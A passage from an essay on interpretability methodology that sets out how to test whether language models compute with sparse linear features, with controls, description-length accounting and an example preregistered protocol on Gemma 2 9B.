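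The result also depends on which concepts are tested. Lee and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which models represented relations linearly when the two items often appeared together in the training text, as countries and capitals do. The study found no linear representation for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. A team that tests only famous examples will therefore tend to confirm the hypothesis. Testing a random sample of concepts with known frequencies avoids this bias.

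Agents would then vary the random seed, dictionary size, SAE design and training text, any of which might explain a failure. Such a sweep could, for example, test the atomic theory's predictions about which latents should recur. It reduces dependence on a single assumption, but all the dictionaries may still share a more basic one, such as that minimising squared error leads to the right features. Networks with planted features can test that assumption directly.

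Controls that lack the proposed features are equally important. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends the control that Heap and colleagues used for SAEs, a copy of the network with random weights. Comparing probes against this control removed some false discoveries and made others look much smaller. But outperforming a random control doesn't establish the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues point out that a statistical test may show only that activations don't follow a simple bell-shaped distribution, which many rival theories also predict.

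For this reason, the test has to compare the sparse dictionary with alternatives that have the same description length. Identifying which 60 of a million latents are active takes 920 bits, and recording their strengths at 8 bits each takes another 480, for a total of 1,400. An alternative that uses dense directions, all active all the time, needs no bits to identify them, so it can use all 1,400 for 175 coordinates at 8 bits each. Describing the dictionary itself also takes about 29 billion bits for activations with 3,584 dimensions. That adds 29 bits per activation if researchers spread the total over a billion activations, but 29,000 if they use only a million. They have to fix the number of activations beforehand as well.

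The units should then predict the effects of interventions that the team didn't use to choose or tune them. The scoring has to allow partial credit, because a test that every method fails can't distinguish the hypothesis from its rivals. According to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests its author can think of. Finally, the team has to publish its code and every run, including failed ones, so that a second agent can repeat the work.

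### An example protocol

The following protocol tests the claim about computation. It uses layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where earlier work found an apparent floor in SAE error. The numbers are illustrative, and defenders and critics of the claim would have to agree on the actual values before starting.

1. **Register the claim.** Defenders predict that later layers compute with features that fit in a dictionary of at most a million entries, with at most 60 active per token. An entry may have up to three dimensions, but the extra coordinates count towards its description length. The claim covers properties that occur at least once in 100,000 tokens, so rarity can't excuse a failure.

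2. **Check the procedure on known networks.** Researchers build 40 small transformers. Half compute with planted sparse features, and half use mechanisms that sparse features describe badly, such as codes based on magnitude. Agents run the full analysis without knowing which is which. If they misjudge more than one network of either kind, the team repairs the procedure and doesn't proceed.

3. **Train the candidates.** Agents train dictionaries with five seeds, four sizes, three designs, three limits on activity and two collections of text, or 360 in all. Those with more than 60 active latents can't rescue the claim, but they show whether a higher limit would have helped. Other agents fit the rivals: dense directions, and components of the network's weights. A dictionary with frozen random directions serves as a further control.

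4. **Write the interventions.** A separate group draws 400 properties at random and writes 100 pairs of texts for each, with the two texts in a pair differing only in that property. The group keeps these texts from everyone who trains or selects a candidate until the candidates are final.

5. **Make the edits.** For each property, 50 pairs serve to choose an edit and the other 50 to test it. An edit gets 0 if it does nothing and 100 if it changes the model's predictions exactly as swapping in the whole activation from the other text would. It may use at most 110 bits. That pays for changing four latents out of a million, or eight of the 175 dense coordinates, and prevents a candidate from winning by replacing everything.

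6. **Add directions built from labels.** Researchers use the first 50 pairs to build the best subspace of up to three dimensions for each property and edit with that.

The last step shows whether a failure comes from a bad dictionary or a false hypothesis, as the supervised dictionary for names did in GPT-2. The main outcomes would be as follows.

| Result | What it favours |
|---|---|
| The dictionary averages at least 70 and leads the rivals and the random control by 10 points, with at least four of the five seeds and both collections of text | The hypothesis |
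| The dictionary stays below 40, but the directions built from labels reach 70 | Linear features that this method failed to find |
| The dictionary and the directions built from labels both stay below 40, larger dictionaries bring no improvement, and the weight components reach 70 | A rival to the hypothesis |
| Every candidate stays below 40 | No side, since the texts or the edits are probably at fault |

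The third result refutes the registered claim only if the winning weight components don't read a few sparse features. To check this, agents could try to express each component using the dictionary's entries and the directions built from labels, without using more bits.

If the dictionary and the weight components tie at 70, the protocol has shown that sparse features describe this layer well, but not that they are the best description. The researchers would then need harder interventions, such as changing two properties at once, where predictions based on different units are more likely to differ.

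How strongly a failure counts against the claim depends on the check on small networks. If that check justifies 95% confidence in the procedure, one failure gives odds of about 7 to 1 against the claim, and repeating it can't raise them above 20 to 1. The confidence should probably be lower, because small networks with known mechanisms may differ from Gemma in ways that matter. Higher odds would require a second team that uses different methods to learn dictionaries and make edits. If each procedure had an independent 95% chance of being sound, repeated failures under both could raise the odds to 400 to 1.
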